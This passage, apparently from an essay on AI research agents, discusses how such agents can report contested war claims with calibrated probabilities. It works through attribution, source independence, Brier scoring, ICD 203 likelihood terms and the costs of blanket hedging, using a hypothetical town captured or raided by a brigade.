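> - *Attribution:* The words "has taken control of T" appear in both the ministry's statement and the news article, which repeats them from the statement.
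> - *Support:* The statement would establish the claim if accurate, but the video would not, because it shows one roof for one minute.
> - *Independence:* All three sources trace back to the brigade, so they count as one.
> - *Probability:* The claim is 60 per cent likely to be true. The ministry has announced a capture for 90 of every 100 towns that its soldiers took and for 60 of every 100 that they only raided. The calculation assumes that a capture and a raid were equally likely beforehand. Confidence in the figure is low, because new footage could easily change it.
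> - *What would change it:* The probability would rise with footage of the brigade's soldiers in other parts of T on a later day, and fall with footage of enemy patrols there after the announcement.

The claim is still false, and in this version the agent still reports it as probably true. But a reader deciding whether to drive into T would learn that there is a 40 per cent chance of meeting the enemy, and that the flag on the town hall is no reason to feel safer. The original sentence included neither piece of information. If the claim were later shown to be false, the agent's Brier penalty for it would be 0.36, compared with 1 for stating it as certain.

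The admission about the searches should also prompt the operator to add a fifth. If that search found the enemy ministry's denial, the agent would have to mention it, as Rasheed and colleagues' measure of contradiction transparency requires. Software could draft some of the other lines. Receipts could supply the attribution line, and a support monitor like Hu and colleagues' could flag a claim that no single source establishes. The independence line would usually need more work.

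The last line is more useful with numbers. Footage from another part of town might appear within three days for 50 of every 100 towns that the brigade captures, but for only 5 of every 100 that it raids. In that case, such footage would raise the probability of capture from 60 to 94 per cent, and three days without any would lower it to 44 per cent. The agent could therefore set a date for revising its judgement even if nobody published anything new.

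For some claims, the agent should report something other than a probability. A single probability for "Half the people of T support Brigade B" would hide the choice of whom to count, so the agent should give both of the poll's figures, 60 and 40 per cent, and explain who is counted in each.

### Length, precision and hedging

The model report replaces a seven-word sentence with more than 200 words. A document with fifty such replacements would run to over 10,000 words, and few people would read it. But most sentences don't need such a long replacement. A football score needs only a link, and an agent can save the full version for contested claims that affect a decision.

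ODNI's rule of putting the main message first also helps. Participants in Ding and colleagues' study looked at the web addresses behind only about a tenth of the answers with citations, so an agent should expect most readers to stop after the opening lines. Those lines must therefore include the main weakness, which for T is that every source depends on the brigade. If that weakness appears only in the fifth line of a list, the list may impress readers just as irrelevant citations do. Researchers could test this by showing people either the short or the long version and measuring which group's confidence comes closer to 60 per cent.

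A figure of 60 per cent may also look more exact than it is. A contributor to The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, argues that the distinctions in ICD 203 are too fine. The contributor has written and edited thousands of assessments, and says that very few used the directive's framework and that analysts mostly just write "likely" or "unlikely". The criticism is a little unfair, because the range for "likely" is 25 points wide. But nobody can distinguish a 54 per cent chance of a capture from a 56 per cent one, even though they fall in different ranges.

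When a report leaves out the number, the uncertainty remains and each reader chooses a number, as Samet's captains did with "possibly true". When he asked them what a new single scale should use, 18 of the 37 wanted words and numbers together, 11 wanted numbers alone and 8 wanted words alone.

The agent can also show how much its figure depends on a guess. If the ministry announced a capture after 80 of every 100 raids instead of 60, the probability for T would be 53 per cent. If it did so after only 30, the probability would be 75 per cent. The agent can therefore report "probably somewhere between 53 and 75 per cent, with 60 as the best estimate". This wording is clumsy but honest, and the estimate of 60 per cent can still be scored later.

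An agent that adds "this could not be independently verified" to every sentence will rarely be wrong, but readers won't be able to tell a doubtful claim from a well-documented one. Such hedging can also help whoever is lying. If an agent writes only that the cause of the Al-Ahli explosion "remains disputed", it gives the heavy air strike explanation the same weight as better-supported ones.

ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements just to minimise the risk of being wrong. The Brier score also penalises such avoidance, since an agent that always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 however much it knows. An agent can hedge less by splitting a sentence into separate claims. It can state without qualification that the ministry announced the capture and that soldiers raised a flag on the town hall, and use "probably" only for the claim that they hold the town.
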